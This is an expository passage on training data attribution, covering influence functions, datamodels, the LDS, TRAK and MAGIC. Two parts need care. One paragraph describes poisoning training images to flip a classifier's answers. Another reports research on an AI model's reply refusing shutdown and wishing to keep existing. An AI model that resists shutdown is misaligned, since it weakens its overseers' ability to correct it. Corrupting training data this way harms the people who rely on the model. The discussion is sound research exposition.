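Koh and Liang also used influence functions to find wrong labels. They flipped the labels of 10% of the emails in a spam dataset, then checked the emails in order of their influence on their own loss. This repaired the dataset faster than checking emails at random or starting with the highest loss. The method can work even when the predicted changes are the wrong size, as long as the emails with wrong labels rank near the top.

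Koh and Liang also used influence functions to attack a network. A similar formula gives the direction in which to alter a training image to raise the loss on a chosen test image. They tested this on a network that told dogs from fish, retraining its last layer after altering the training data. For 335 of the 591 test images that the network had originally classified correctly, they could flip the answer by making an invisible change to one of the 1,800 training images. With ten altered images, they could flip the answer for all but one. Because they retrained the layer, this is good evidence that the formula gives a useful direction, at least when only the last layer changes.

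### Groups of examples

Many practical questions are about groups of training examples, such as all the savannah photos or everything that one worker labelled. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, built 1,700 groups for each of five datasets, with each group containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples. They mostly chose examples that were alike or that influenced a test example in the same direction, to make the approximation as bad as possible. Then they retrained logistic regression models, leaving out one group at a time.

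The predicted effects were often far from the true ones, and usually too small, as in the mean example. Yet they ranked the groups well, with rank correlations from 0.89 to 0.99. Someone could use them to find which group matters most, but not how much it matters.

Koh and colleagues could not fully explain this success. They proved that good rankings are not guaranteed, and built artificial datasets in which the predicted effect of removing a group can have the wrong sign. The risk of error is greatest when a group provides most of the resistance to moving the parameters in some direction. Removing one member then has little effect, but removing the whole group leaves the parameters free to move in that direction. Such failures seem to have been rare on real data, at least for the models they tried.

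A more accurate method, the Newton step, computes the Hessian from the examples that remain. For the mean, this gives exactly −2 and −3, because the method is exact when the loss is quadratic. Its predictions were very close to the real changes on most of the datasets Koh and colleagues tested. However, *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) points out that each group requires a new Hessian inversion, and that we can no longer add up the effects of individual examples.

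### Why the derivation fails for deep networks

The derivation assumes that the loss has one lowest point and that training reaches it. Neither is usually true of a deep network.

A small change to the mean example shows the first problem. Suppose the model has two parameters, $a$ and $b$, and outputs $a+b$. Every pair that adds up to 6 is equally good, so the loss is shaped like a valley with a level floor instead of a bowl. The curvature along the floor is zero, and inverting $H$ would require dividing by it, so $H$ has no inverse.

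The usual fix is damping, which makes the calculation possible by adding a small number $\lambda$ to the resistance in every direction. Damping also changes the answer. With $\lambda=0.1$, the predicted effect of removing 12 is −1.43, close to the −1.5 we had before. With $\lambda=1$, it shrinks to −1.

All the points along this valley produce the same output, but in a real network, parameters that fit the training set equally well can give different answers for new photos. Retraining from scratch may reach any of these parameters, depending on the random starting values and the order of the examples. The influence function is based only on the area around the network we already have.

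The second problem is that developers often stop training early, to save computing power or keep the network from fitting the training examples too closely. The gradients then don't cancel out, so further training changes the network even if nobody removes an example. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, saw this on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photos. They gave a trained network two more passes through all the photos, and its loss on one test photo fell by 0.679. A change this large can easily hide the effect of removing a single photo.

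We can avoid these assumptions by following an example's effect through every step of training, as *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) describes. We can also avoid them by changing what we predict. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) predict how the distribution of outputs over many random training runs depends on the data. An example can strongly affect this distribution without changing its average.

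### How fragile the estimates are

Basu and colleagues tested how badly these problems affect the predictions. They began with a tiny network that classifies iris flowers, for which they could compute the Hessian exactly. The rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.97 when they trained it with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that makes the loss more bowl-shaped, and 0.51 when they trained it without. Making the network deeper or wider also lowered the correlation, which fell from 0.82 to 0.56 as they widened the layers from 8 to 50 units.

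On MNIST, the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.87 for a small convolutional network like the one Koh and Liang used, but only 0.22 for a ResNet-50. These figures are for the test image with the highest loss and for networks trained with weight decay. The correlation also varied with the choice of test image and training examples. For the small network, predictions were much better for the most influential training images than for less influential ones.

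There were exceptions on CIFAR-10, where some fairly deep networks had rank correlations above 0.6 and a few did better without weight decay than with it. So we can't reliably judge whether to trust an estimate from the network's depth and its use of weight decay.

On ImageNet, the correlations were below 0.15, but this is weak evidence against influence functions because the retraining results were so noisy. Basu and colleagues suggest removing groups of photos instead, which should have effects large enough to measure.

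### A different question

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, asked why the predictions and the retraining results disagree. They split the disagreement into five parts. Two are errors of calculation, since the method replaces a curve with a straight line and usually only approximates $H^{-1}$. The other three are differences between the calculation and leave-one-out retraining:

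- The calculation starts from the finished network, while retraining starts from scratch.
- Damping keeps the parameters close to their current values.
- Retraining can also change a network simply by training it for longer.

In their experiments on neural networks, these three differences accounted for most of the disagreement. They concluded that the estimates are good answers to a question about the finished network. Suppose we adjust its parameters to raise its loss on one training example, while keeping its outputs on the training set and its parameters close to what they were. How would the output we care about change? The new parameters solve

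$$\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n D_j(\theta,\theta^s)\;-\;\frac1n L(z_i,\theta)\;+\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta^s\|^2 ,$$

where $\theta^s$ are the parameters at the end of training, even if training stopped early. $D_j$ measures how far the output on training example $j$ has moved from its old value. For a squared loss, it is half the squared difference. The second term rewards a higher loss on the example we want to remove, and the third penalises movement of the parameters. Bae and colleagues call the solution the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF.

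For the mean of four numbers, with $\lambda=0$, the solution after removing 12 is 4, exactly as with real retraining. The two questions have different answers in deep networks. To compare them, Bae and colleagues removed 20 random training examples, one at a time, from networks trained on MNIST. These are the correlations between the influence estimates and the measured changes in test loss:

| Network | Retrained from scratch | Retrained from the finished network | PBRF |
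|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The overall pattern is clear, but the individual figures for retraining come from only 20 removals, so we shouldn't rely on them much. For example, a few extreme values probably caused the −0.55, since the corresponding rank correlation is 0.01.

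Bae and colleagues argue that influence functions are therefore not really fragile, and that the PBRF serves many of the same purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples. They also consider the effect of longer training a nuisance to exclude. This is a reasonable defence for someone who wants to clean a dataset, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the classifier would still have predicted "zebra" if it had been trained without the savannah photos. The PBRF describes a small adjustment to the trained model, not the result of a different training run.

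Researchers have largely accepted the new interpretation. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says that the original form of influence functions performs poorly in practice and presents the PBRF as a way to avoid its unrealistic assumptions. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) tests estimates of group influence against the PBRF. A close match shows that the calculation is accurate, but not that retraining would have the predicted effect.

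### Scaling up to language models

The Hessian has one row and one column for every parameter, so for a model with 52 billion parameters it would have more than $10^{21}$ entries. Koh and Liang avoided writing out the whole matrix by approximating $H^{-1}q$ in many small steps, each taking about as much computation as a gradient. They then reused the result for all the training examples. But the approximation can take thousands of steps, and it must be repeated for every new query.

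Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, replaced the matrix with a compact approximation called EK-FAC. They started from a version of the Hessian that treats the network's outputs as linear in its parameters, which guarantees that the resistance is never negative. They then simplified it in three steps:

1. They ignored interactions between layers, so that each layer has its own matrix. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, and so a million parameters, this matrix still has $10^{12}$ entries.
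2. They assumed that the layer's inputs vary independently of the gradients at its outputs. Two matrices with a million entries each can then stand in for the large one.
3. These two matrices determine a million directions in which the parameters can move. EK-FAC keeps the directions but measures the resistance along each one again, which adds another million numbers.

The third step distinguishes EK-FAC from an older method, K-FAC. In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong and Mlodozeniec (2025) found that K-FAC's inaccurate resistance values caused most of its error, and that better Hessian approximations consistently gave better influence scores.

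Even if approximating the Hessian takes little computation, computing the gradient of every training text would take as much as training the model. For most of their experiments, Grosse and colleagues therefore searched a sample of at least 10 million passages and used each gradient for many queries at once. In small networks and a language model with 810 million parameters, EK-FAC agreed with the PBRF about as well as the older step-by-step method did, and was much faster when there were several queries. The researchers did not compare EK-FAC's predictions with retrained language models, because retraining would have taken far too much computation. So their study lacks the evidence that the linear datamodeling score provides by comparing predictions with models retrained on random subsets of the data.

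### What the language models seemed to learn from

Each query was a prompt and a response, and Grosse and colleagues looked for the training passages that most increased the probability of the response. They found no typical response that depended on just a few passages. In a 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. Famous quotations were an exception, as the most influential passages contained the quotation itself.

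Larger models seemed to draw on passages with a similar meaning, not just similar words. In one query, an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down, saying it would like to continue existing. For the model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages, including one about coalition politics in Israel, shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the query but little else. For the model with 52 billion parameters, the most influential passages included a science fiction scene in which a crew says goodbye to its computer and a story about a man close to death in a desert.

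Grosse and colleagues took this as weak evidence that the assistant was imitating what it had read rather than planning to preserve itself. They call it weak because an ability to plan might come from many passages that each have little influence. The assistant was also larger than any of the models they analysed and had gone through further training. The scores therefore help explain how such a response became possible, but not why the assistant gave it. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) has since extended the method to models that go through a second stage of training.

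The most surprising result was that a training sentence's influence depended on its word order. The researchers invented a fact, "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff", and asked which training sentences would help a model to complete it with the name. Sentences that gave the description before the name had a strong influence, even when reworded, while those that began with the name had much less. Deleting the description from the name-first sentences didn't change their influence, so it came from the name alone. Translation showed the same pattern. When the researchers put the Mandarin text before the English in one influential passage, its influence on an English-to-Mandarin translation fell from 0.116 to 0.030.

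Grosse and colleagues suggest that a model handles the words it has read in its lower layers and the words it is about to predict in its upper layers, so learning a fact in one order changes different layers from those needed to use it in the other. But they caution that their scores only describe small changes around the trained model. A model that saw the reversed sentences throughout training might still learn to use the fact in both directions.

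## Datamodels: learning to predict the result of retraining

An influence function starts from one finished network, and for deep networks it is often poor at predicting the result of retraining from scratch. Ilyas and colleagues instead retrained networks on hundreds of thousands of different training sets. From the results they learned a rule, which they call a datamodel, that predicts the outcome for training sets nobody has tried. A datamodel is a surrogate like the one Shah and colleagues fitted, except that its input is which training photos were included rather than which filters were switched off.

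### How to fit a datamodel

Each datamodel is about a single target example, such as one test photo. To build it, we

1. draw a random subset of the training set, for instance half of the photos;
2. train a new network on that subset from scratch;
3. run the network on the target photo and record one number;
4. repeat this many times, and then fit a weighted sum that predicts the number from the list of photos in the subset.

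Ilyas and colleagues recorded the margin, which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest of the other logits. It is positive when the network classifies the photo correctly. The margin reflects the network's confidence as well as whether the answer was right, and because it is continuous, it suits their fitting method better than a binary measure would.

Let $w_{ji}$ be 1 if training photo $i$ is in subset $j$ and 0 if it isn't, and let $y_j$ be the margin of the network trained on that subset. With $m$ subsets and $n$ training photos, the fit solves

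$$\min_{\theta_0,\,\theta}\;\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\Big(\theta_0+\sum_{i=1}^n\theta_i\,w_{ji}-y_j\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^n|\theta_i| .$$

The first term is the average squared error. The second penalises large weights and pushes most of them to exactly zero, on the assumption that any one prediction depends on a small part of the training set. Without the penalty, each datamodel's 50,000 weights would fit the random differences between training runs. Datamodels fitted to all 300,000 networks with no penalty predicted less accurately than those fitted to 10,000 networks with a well-chosen penalty.

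The 300,000 networks, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10, were only part of the work. Ilyas and colleagues trained another 1.5 million on random tenths of the data, and more on other fractions. They also trained several hundred thousand on Functional Map of the World, a collection of satellite images. Fortunately, the same networks serve for every target, since anyone who has trained a network can run it on all the test photos. The 300,000 networks therefore gave a datamodel for each of the 10,000 test photos, and for each of the 50,000 training photos too. (For a training photo, the fit uses only the networks that never saw it.)

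A datamodel predicts the average result of a learning algorithm, so it can't explain why one particular network got a photo wrong when others trained on the same data got it right.

### Predictions for new training sets

To test the datamodels, Ilyas and colleagues drew new random halves of CIFAR-10, trained 100 networks on each and averaged their margins. The correlation between predicted and actual margins was above 0.99. This figure pools all the test photos, and some are easy for nearly every network while others are hard, so predicting only each photo's average margin could also give a high correlation. The researchers plotted three photos separately and found a clear linear relationship for each, which is better evidence that the datamodels capture the effect of changing the training set.

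They then tested deliberately chosen removals. For each target photo, they removed between 10 and 1,280 photos from the full training set and retrained. They chose these photos in five ways, such as by largest datamodel weight or highest influence score. The predicted effect of removing a group is the sum of its members' weights. Predicted and actual effects had a rank correlation of 0.98 on CIFAR-10 and 0.94 on the satellite images, again pooled over targets. This accuracy was not guaranteed, because the datamodels had learned only from random subsets of a fixed size.

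### How few photos a prediction depends on

If the predictions are right, a datamodel can show how fragile a classification is. Removing the training photos with the largest positive weights lowers the predicted margin fastest. For each of 300 CIFAR-10 test photos, Ilyas and colleagues removed the top 10, 20, 40 and so on, retrained each time, and estimated how many removals would bring the average margin below zero.

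Removing 250 or fewer training photos, at most 0.5% of the training set, was enough to make the networks misclassify about half of the test photos. For a fifth of the test photos, removing fewer than 40 was enough. The researchers checked these sets by retraining without them, and in over 90% of cases the new networks misclassified the photo on average. The sets may not be the smallest possible, so the networks' predictions could be even more fragile. With the best of the other selection methods they tried, the researchers had to remove over 600 training photos per test photo to get a fifth of the test photos misclassified.

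Mislabeling training photos does more damage than removing them, since it trains the network on false information. For half of the test photos, mislabeling 35 chosen training photos was enough to change the network's answer.

The photos with the largest weights also tend to look like the target. Those with positive weights usually belong to the same class, and those with negative weights to a different one. Ilyas and colleagues used this to look for leakage, where a test photo or a near-copy of it is also in the training set, so a network can classify it from memory. They showed crowd workers each CIFAR-10 test photo with the ten training photos that had the largest weights, and asked whether any came from the same scene. For roughly 10% of the test photos, more than half of the workers said yes to one of the ten. Researchers had used CIFAR-10 for over a decade to compare image classifiers,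 and some of the accuracy they measured may have come from memorized photos.

### Why a weighted sum can work

Training takes hundreds of small steps through a complicated loss landscape, and there is no obvious reason why its result should be a sum of separate contributions from the training examples. Ilyas and colleagues admit that they have "very little justification" for this assumption beyond its success.

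*Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) offers a partial explanation. Any function of a training set can be written as a constant plus terms for each example, each pair, each triple and so on. The paper proves that the best weighted sum captures the constant and the single-example terms exactly, and that its average squared error is the total size of the remaining terms. It also proves that, without the penalty, an example's weight is the average effect of adding it to a random training set. An influence function instead measures the effect of a tiny change to the full training set.

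A weighted sum therefore works well if the interactions are small. Saunshi and colleagues argue that they should be small whenever training sets that share many examples lead to similar outputs. Removing any one of ten examples can change a term that involves all ten. If such terms dominated, replacing a few examples would often change the output a lot, which usually doesn't happen with a network trained on thousands of photos.

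They used this argument to estimate the error without fitting a datamodel, by comparing networks trained on overlapping subsets. For almost half of 1,000 test examples, the error was less than a tenth of the average squared margin. A photo that every network classifies confidently has a large squared margin, so its error looks small by this measure even if the datamodel explains little of how the margin varies between training sets. This may partly explain why the fit looked worst for photos near the boundary between two classes, where margins are close to zero.

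Whether the effects of removing training examples add up also depends on which output is measured. Suppose that a test photo has ten close relatives in the training set, and that the log-odds of the correct answer are $k-5$ when $k$ of the ten are present. (The log-odds are $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class.) Removing one relative lowers the log-odds from 5 to 4, and removing all ten lowers them from 5 to −5, ten times as much. But the probability falls from 0.993 to 0.982 when one relative is removed, and to 0.007 when all ten are. The ten separate effects on the probability add up to about 0.11, while removing all ten together lowers it by 0.99. Saunshi and colleagues prove a general version of this result and suggest that it helps explain why datamodels work for margins, which behave much like log-odds.

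### Where a weighted sum fails

Some interactions remain whatever the output. The simplest case is two training photos, A and B, either of which is enough to teach the network what it needs:

| Photos in the training set | Actual output | Best weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.25 |
| A only | 1 | 0.75 |
| B only | 1 | 0.75 |
| Both | 1 | 1.25 |

Each photo gets a weight of 0.5. The datamodel correctly predicts that removing both lowers the output by 1, but it also predicts that removing A alone lowers it by 0.5, when removing A alone has no effect. Leave-one-out retraining correctly gives zero for each photo, but adding these zeros wrongly predicts that removing both has no effect.

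Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, built a task full of such interactions. A small network had to chain three steps of arithmetic, such as adding 4, then 7, then 3. Some groups of training data taught the same step and could replace each other, but the network needed at least one group for every step. After 1,024 retraining runs, the linear datamodel's squared error was 0.669, compared with 0.071 for their best datamodel with interactions. The gap was smaller when they fine-tuned a language model on facts about people's sports and music. There the linear datamodel explained 58% of the variation between training subsets, and one with interactions explained 67%. Strong interactions can make a weighted sum predict poorly, but the second result suggests that they may do less harm when the training task isn't designed to include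 them.

The weights also depend on the size of the random subsets, so a weight can't be interpreted without knowing that size. Ilyas and colleagues use the example of a typical photo of a plane against a blue sky. Any random half of the training set contains plenty of similar planes, so the margin hardly varies and no single photo gets much weight. In a random tenth, similar planes are sometimes scarce, so their effect can show up in the weights. An unusual photo that depends on two or three others needs larger subsets, because those others are nearly always missing from small ones. For one test photo, the datamodel fitted on tenths revealed a set of near-duplicates in the training data that the one fitted on halves had missed.

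### The linear datamodeling score

Testing on random subsets makes sense for other attribution methods as well. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, turned it into a standard measure, the linear datamodeling score or LDS. It applies to any method that gives each training example $i$ a score $\tau_i$. The method's prediction for a training subset $S$ is the sum of the scores of the examples in it, and the LDS for one target is

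$$\text{LDS}=\rho\Big(\big(f(S_1),\dots,f(S_m)\big),\;\big(\textstyle\sum_{i\in S_1}\tau_i,\dots,\sum_{i\in S_m}\tau_i\big)\Big),$$

where $f(S_j)$ is the actual output after training on subset $S_j$ and $\rho$ is the rank correlation. Park and colleagues used 100 random halves of the training set, averaged the outputs of five networks trained on each, and then averaged the LDS over 2,000 targets.

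Here is an invented case with four subsets:

| Subset | Predicted output | Rank | Actual output | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.4 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 3 | 1.3 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 4 | 2.0 | 4 |

The ranks differ by 0, 1, 1 and 0. The sum of the squared differences is 2, so the rank correlation is

$$1-\frac{6\times 2}{4\,(4^2-1)}=0.8 .$$

This is a high score, yet every prediction is too low, by between 0.6 and 1.1. Some of that error is harmless if we only want to know how the output changes from one training set to another, since adding 0.9 to every prediction makes the first two exactly right. But the predicted change from subset 3 to subset 4 is also wrong. The output rises by 0.7, and the predicted rise is 0.2. Multiplying all four predictions by ten would make the predicted changes much too large, but the score would still be 0.8.

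A high LDS is therefore good evidence that a method can rank random training subsets, but it is no evidence that the method predicts the size of an effect correctly. We need that size to tell whether removing data would flip an answer, because the answer flips when the margin falls below zero.

### Random subsets and chosen removals

Someone who suspects the savannah photos wants to remove all of them, but the LDS never tests removing a whole group like this. If 1,000 of the 50,000 training photos show savannah, a random half will contain about 500 of them, and almost always between 450 and 550. A method could accurately predict the effect of going from 550 to 450 and still be wrong about going to zero. *Concept-TRAK* (2025) raises a similar objection for common attributes, such as glasses in photos of faces. Networks can learn these from a few examples, so removing examples may have little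 effect until most are gone, and then the effect may increase sharply. To test predictions about chosen removals, researchers have to make those removals, as Ilyas and colleagues did for datamodels.

The LDS can also break down when the scores are correct. Heidari and colleagues describe four groups of training data, where the network succeeds only if it is trained on at least one of groups 1 and 2 and at least one of groups 3 and 4. All four groups play the same role, so each has a Shapley value of ¼, and the predicted output for any two groups is ½. Four of the six possible pairs actually succeed and the other two fail, because success depends on which groups are combined, and a sum of single scores can't represent that. If we test on pairs, the predictions are all the same, so they can't be ranked and the LDS is undefined.

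A low LDS isn't always the method's fault either. Networks trained on the same subset differ by chance, and averaging five of them removes only part of this noise. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, show that with $R$ networks per subset, an ordinary correlation shrinks by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}},$$

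where $\lambda$ is now the variance due to chance divided by the variance due to the choice of subset. Their estimate of $\lambda$ for a typical CIFAR-10 target is 3.43. With five networks per subset, even perfect predictions would get an LDS of only about three quarters. For a language task on which they fine-tuned BERT, $\lambda$ was 0.19 and the loss almost negligible, so the same LDS means different things on different datasets. Vary and colleagues propose estimating the noise and correcting for it. On their three datasets, this let them reproduce the usual five-network score with two to five times fewer training runs.

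The compute needed for retraining is still a problem for large models. *Bergson* (2026) describes a software library for data attribution. The library includes a version of the LDS that takes hundreds of retraining runs, and substitute tests for models too large to retrain that often.

### TRAK: a cheaper approximation

Fitting datamodels takes even more computation than testing them. *DsDm* (2024), which uses datamodels to choose training data, notes that regression finds the best possible weights if there are enough retrained networks, but that collecting the results takes a lot of computation. To get similar predictions from a handful of networks, Park and colleagues developed TRAK (short for "tracing with the randomly-projected after kernel"), which replaces the network with a much simpler model that already has a good leave-one-out formula.

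The first step is to linearise the network, using the same gradient approximation as for the grey square but changing the parameters instead of the pixels. Training this simplified network to classify photos is the same as fitting a logistic regression with each photo's gradient as the input instead of its pixels. For tasks with many classes, Park and colleagues use the log-odds of the correct class as the output, which also reduces the problem to one logistic regression.

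These gradients are far too long to work with, since each has one entry per parameter. TRAK multiplies them by a random matrix that shortens them to thousands of numbers (20,000 for CIFAR-10). This loses little information that matters, because the regression depends on the dot products between gradients, which a random projection roughly preserves.

Statisticians have had a formula for the effect of removing one example from a logistic regression since 1981. In TRAK's simplified version, the score of training example $i$ is

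$$\tau_i=\phi(z)^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i\,(1-p_i).$$

Here $\phi(z)$ and $\phi_i$ are the shortened gradients of the target and of training example $i$, the rows of $\Phi$ are the shortened gradients of all the training examples, and $p_i$ is the probability the network gives to the correct label of example $i$. An example the network already fits almost perfectly gets a score near zero. The formula closely resembles an influence function, with $\Phi^\top\Phi$ in place of the Hessian, and Park and colleagues point out that one can derive it as one.

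Finally, TRAK averages over several networks, each trained on a different random subset, to reduce the effect of chance in training. For tasks with many classes, it also sets the smallest scores to zero, as the penalty in a datamodel does.

Park and colleagues tested TRAK on three image datasets and one language task. Its LDS was similar to that of datamodels, with less than a hundredth of the computation on average. On CIFAR-10, one version scored 0.355 with 100 networks, and 0.329 when the 100 networks were snapshots from only five training runs. These scores can't be compared with the datamodels' correlation of 0.99. The LDS is calculated separately for each target and then averaged, so predicting which photos are easy doesn't raise it, and noise keeps it well below 1 on this dataset.

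TRAK also did well when the examples to remove were chosen deliberately. With 100 networks, it was about as good as datamodels fitted on 50,000 networks at finding small sets of photos whose removal flips a prediction. Park and colleagues also trained a version of CLIP, which matches images with descriptions, and removed the 400 training examples that TRAK ranked highest for a particular image and caption. This lowered the match between that image and caption by 0.36 on a normalised scale. Removing the 400 examples that were most similar by CLIP's own measure lowered it by 0.11.

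Even so, TRAK and datamodels often disagree about individual examples. Among the training photos with a non-zero datamodel weight, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.26. For a version of influence functions that used only the network's last layer, the correlation with the datamodel scores was 0.03. Two methods can therefore predict the effect of large changes to the training set about equally well and still give quite different lists of the photos that matter most, so a high LDS is weak evidence that any particular photo belongs on the list.

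Later methods have outperformed TRAK. One is MAGIC, in which Ilyas and Engstrom compute a gradient through the whole training run instead of linearising the finished network.

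## Data attribution in large models

A datamodel predicts what a learning algorithm would produce on average from a different training set. Someone who finds a mistake in one particular classifier may instead want to know how that classifier would have turned out without the savannah photos. Ilyas and Engstrom call this problem single-model data attribution and developed MAGIC to solve it.

### The average network and this network

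Suppose we retrain without the savannah photos three times, with different random choices, and the margin for a zebra photo comes out as 1, 2 and 6 (invented figures). A method that predicted 4 has an average squared error of (9 + 4 + 4)/3, or about 5.67. The best single prediction is the mean, 3, and even that has an error of about 4.67, because the three networks differ although their training data were the same. For any dataset $w$, the error splits into two parts:

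$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f(w)-f(w))^2\big]=\underbrace{\big(\hat f(w)-\mathbb{E}[f(w)]\big)^2}_{\text{reducible}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(w)-\mathbb{E}[f(w)])^2\big]}_{\text{irreducible}}$$

In the example, a better method could remove the reducible part, which is 1, but no method can remove the other 4.67 by studying the data.

Ilyas and Engstrom eliminate the irreducible part of the error by changing what they predict. They fix the starting parameters, the order of the examples and every other random choice, so that each dataset produces exactly one network. To remove an example, they set its weight to zero wherever it appears in training and leave everything else unchanged. The output $f(w)$ is then a single fixed number, so a prediction can match it exactly.

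A method that perfectly predicted the outcome of retraining for every set of random choices would also give the average outcome, since we could average its predictions. A method that predicts only the average can't recover the individual outcomes or their spread, which can also matter. In a small regression task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a training point whose removal shifted the average prediction only modestly but made retrained models disagree much more with each other. A developer who wants repeatable results could look for examples whose presence increases disagreement and remove them.

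### Differentiating through training

MAGIC uses a metagradient, a gradient taken through the whole training run with respect to a choice made before training. When that choice is the list of example weights, the metagradient is the list of influences $I_i$ defined earlier. Koh and Liang's formula gives these influences only if training ends at the single lowest point of the loss. MAGIC differentiates through the actual training steps, so it needs no Hessian or damping, and training can stop early.

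A model with one parameter shows how this works. The parameter starts at 0, and training takes one step on the example 4 and then one on the example 12. Each step moves the parameter halfway to the example, so it goes from 0 to 2 and then to 7. An example with a weight below 1 moves the parameter proportionally less.

We find the slopes by working backwards. The last step moved the parameter by 5, so the slope for the example 12 is 5. The first step moved it by 2, but the second step halved the effect of that movement. (Starting the second step from 1 instead of 2 would have led to 6.5 instead of 7.) The slope for the example 4 is therefore 2 × 0.5 = 1. To predict the effect of a removal, we subtract the slopes from 7:

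| Removed | Predicted final value | Actual final value |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 12 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 and 12 | 1 | 0 |

The slopes are exact, but the last prediction is wrong because the two examples interact. The second step halves the effect of the first, so removing the second step leaves the first with its full effect.

A real training run has thousands of steps and up to billions of parameters, but the calculation is the same. Let $s_t$ be the state of training before step $t$, meaning the parameters and any running averages that the training method keeps. Then

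$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial w}=\sum_{t}\frac{\partial f}{\partial s_{t+1}}\cdot\frac{\partial s_{t+1}}{\partial w},$$

where the second factor counts only the direct effect of the weights at step $t$. Each term multiplies how far an example moved the network at one step by how much that movement still mattered at the end.

The calculation runs from the last training step to the first and needs the state at every step, but a large run has too many states to store in memory. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) solves this with an algorithm called REPLAY, which saves a few states and recomputes the others as needed. Recomputing works because a run with fixed random choices always passes through the same states.

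For a run of 1,000 steps, we could save every hundredth state. We then rerun the last hundred steps, saving every tenth state, and rerun the last ten, saving every state. After working backwards through those ten steps, we delete their states and recompute the ten before. By Engstrom and colleagues' formula, this requires storing about 30 states instead of 1,000 and takes about four times as many steps as an ordinary run.

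One metagradient gives predictions for every possible removal. If $R$ is the group of removed examples and $f(\mathbf 1)$ is the output after training on everything, the prediction is

$$\hat f = f(\mathbf 1)-\sum_{i\in R} I_i .$$

This has the same form as a datamodel, but the numbers come from a single run instead of many retrained networks.

### When the slope is useless

An exact slope is only useful if the output changes fairly steadily as we change the weights of training examples. Lowering an example's weight by 2% should change the output about twice as much as lowering it by 1%. When training is not smooth in this sense, the output jumps up and down as the weight changes, and the slope at one weight is almost useless for predicting the output at a slightly different weight.

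Standard training often isn't smooth. When Engstrom and colleagues applied REPLAY to ordinary training routines, many of the metagradients were infinite. To find better routines, they trained a network three times: once on the original images, once with the images altered slightly, and once with them altered twice as much in the same direction. If most of the parameters move the same way from the first run to the second as from the second to the third, the routine is fairly smooth. For an image network on CIFAR-10, training became smoother when they widened the layers, scaled down the final output, and normalised before each layer's activation function instead of after it. The smoothest routines lost only a little accuracy.

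For language models, Ilyas and Engstrom add a small constant to a term that the training method divides by, which keeps the steps and the metagradient from growing too large. They also found that it was enough to train a network normally for a few hundred steps and compute the metagradient only after that, though MAGIC then can't attribute anything to the data in those first steps. In all these cases the predictions are for the modified routine, so they don't apply directly to a network already trained in the standard way.

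### Nearly perfect predictions for small removals

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing random groups of training examples and retraining with the same random choices. For a small image network, a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10, each group was 1% of the training images. The rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96, against 0.25 for the better of two other methods, TRAK and EK-FAC. They also fine-tuned the language model Gemma-2B on roughly 300,000 instructions with answers and measured its loss on exam questions. MAGIC's correlation was 0.97, while the other two methods did no better than chance.

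MAGIC's predictions also have the right scale, nearly matching the true losses for the individual test examples plotted. The predictions of TRAK and EK-FAC were off by orders of magnitude, so Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale them for the comparison.

The test favours MAGIC because neither TRAK nor EK-FAC follows the course of an individual training run. TRAK's poor results on this test are therefore compatible with its better results in predicting averages.

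MAGIC's predictions get worse as the removed group grows, for the same reason that the prediction for removing both 4 and 12 was wrong. In a later experiment on CIFAR-10, *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reports an LDS of 0.91 for removals of 1% and 0.78 for removals of 5%. For a language model fine-tuned on short children's stories, the score was above 0.99 for both sizes, so how quickly the predictions get worse depends a lot on the task. All these groups were random, so the scores don't show how well MAGIC would predict the effect of a chosen removal, such as taking out every savannah photo.

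### Many queries from a few replays

Each query, such as the loss on one test photo, needs its own metagradient, which takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. For a single query on CIFAR-10, this is still 20 to 100 times faster than TRAK or EK-FAC, which have to process the training data in ways that save time only when there are many queries. But explaining the losses on all 10,000 test photos would take as much computation as 30,000 to 50,000 training runs. For a language model that cost $100 million to train, a single query about the whole run would cost several hundred million dollars.

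Chen and colleagues reduce the number of replays by measuring mixtures of queries. Differentiation is linear, so running REPLAY on a weighted sum of losses gives the same weighted sum of their lists of influences. With 500 queries, we might measure only 50 well-chosen mixtures, then estimate each query's influences as the closest combination of the measured lists. Finding that combination requires one extra pass through training for each replay.

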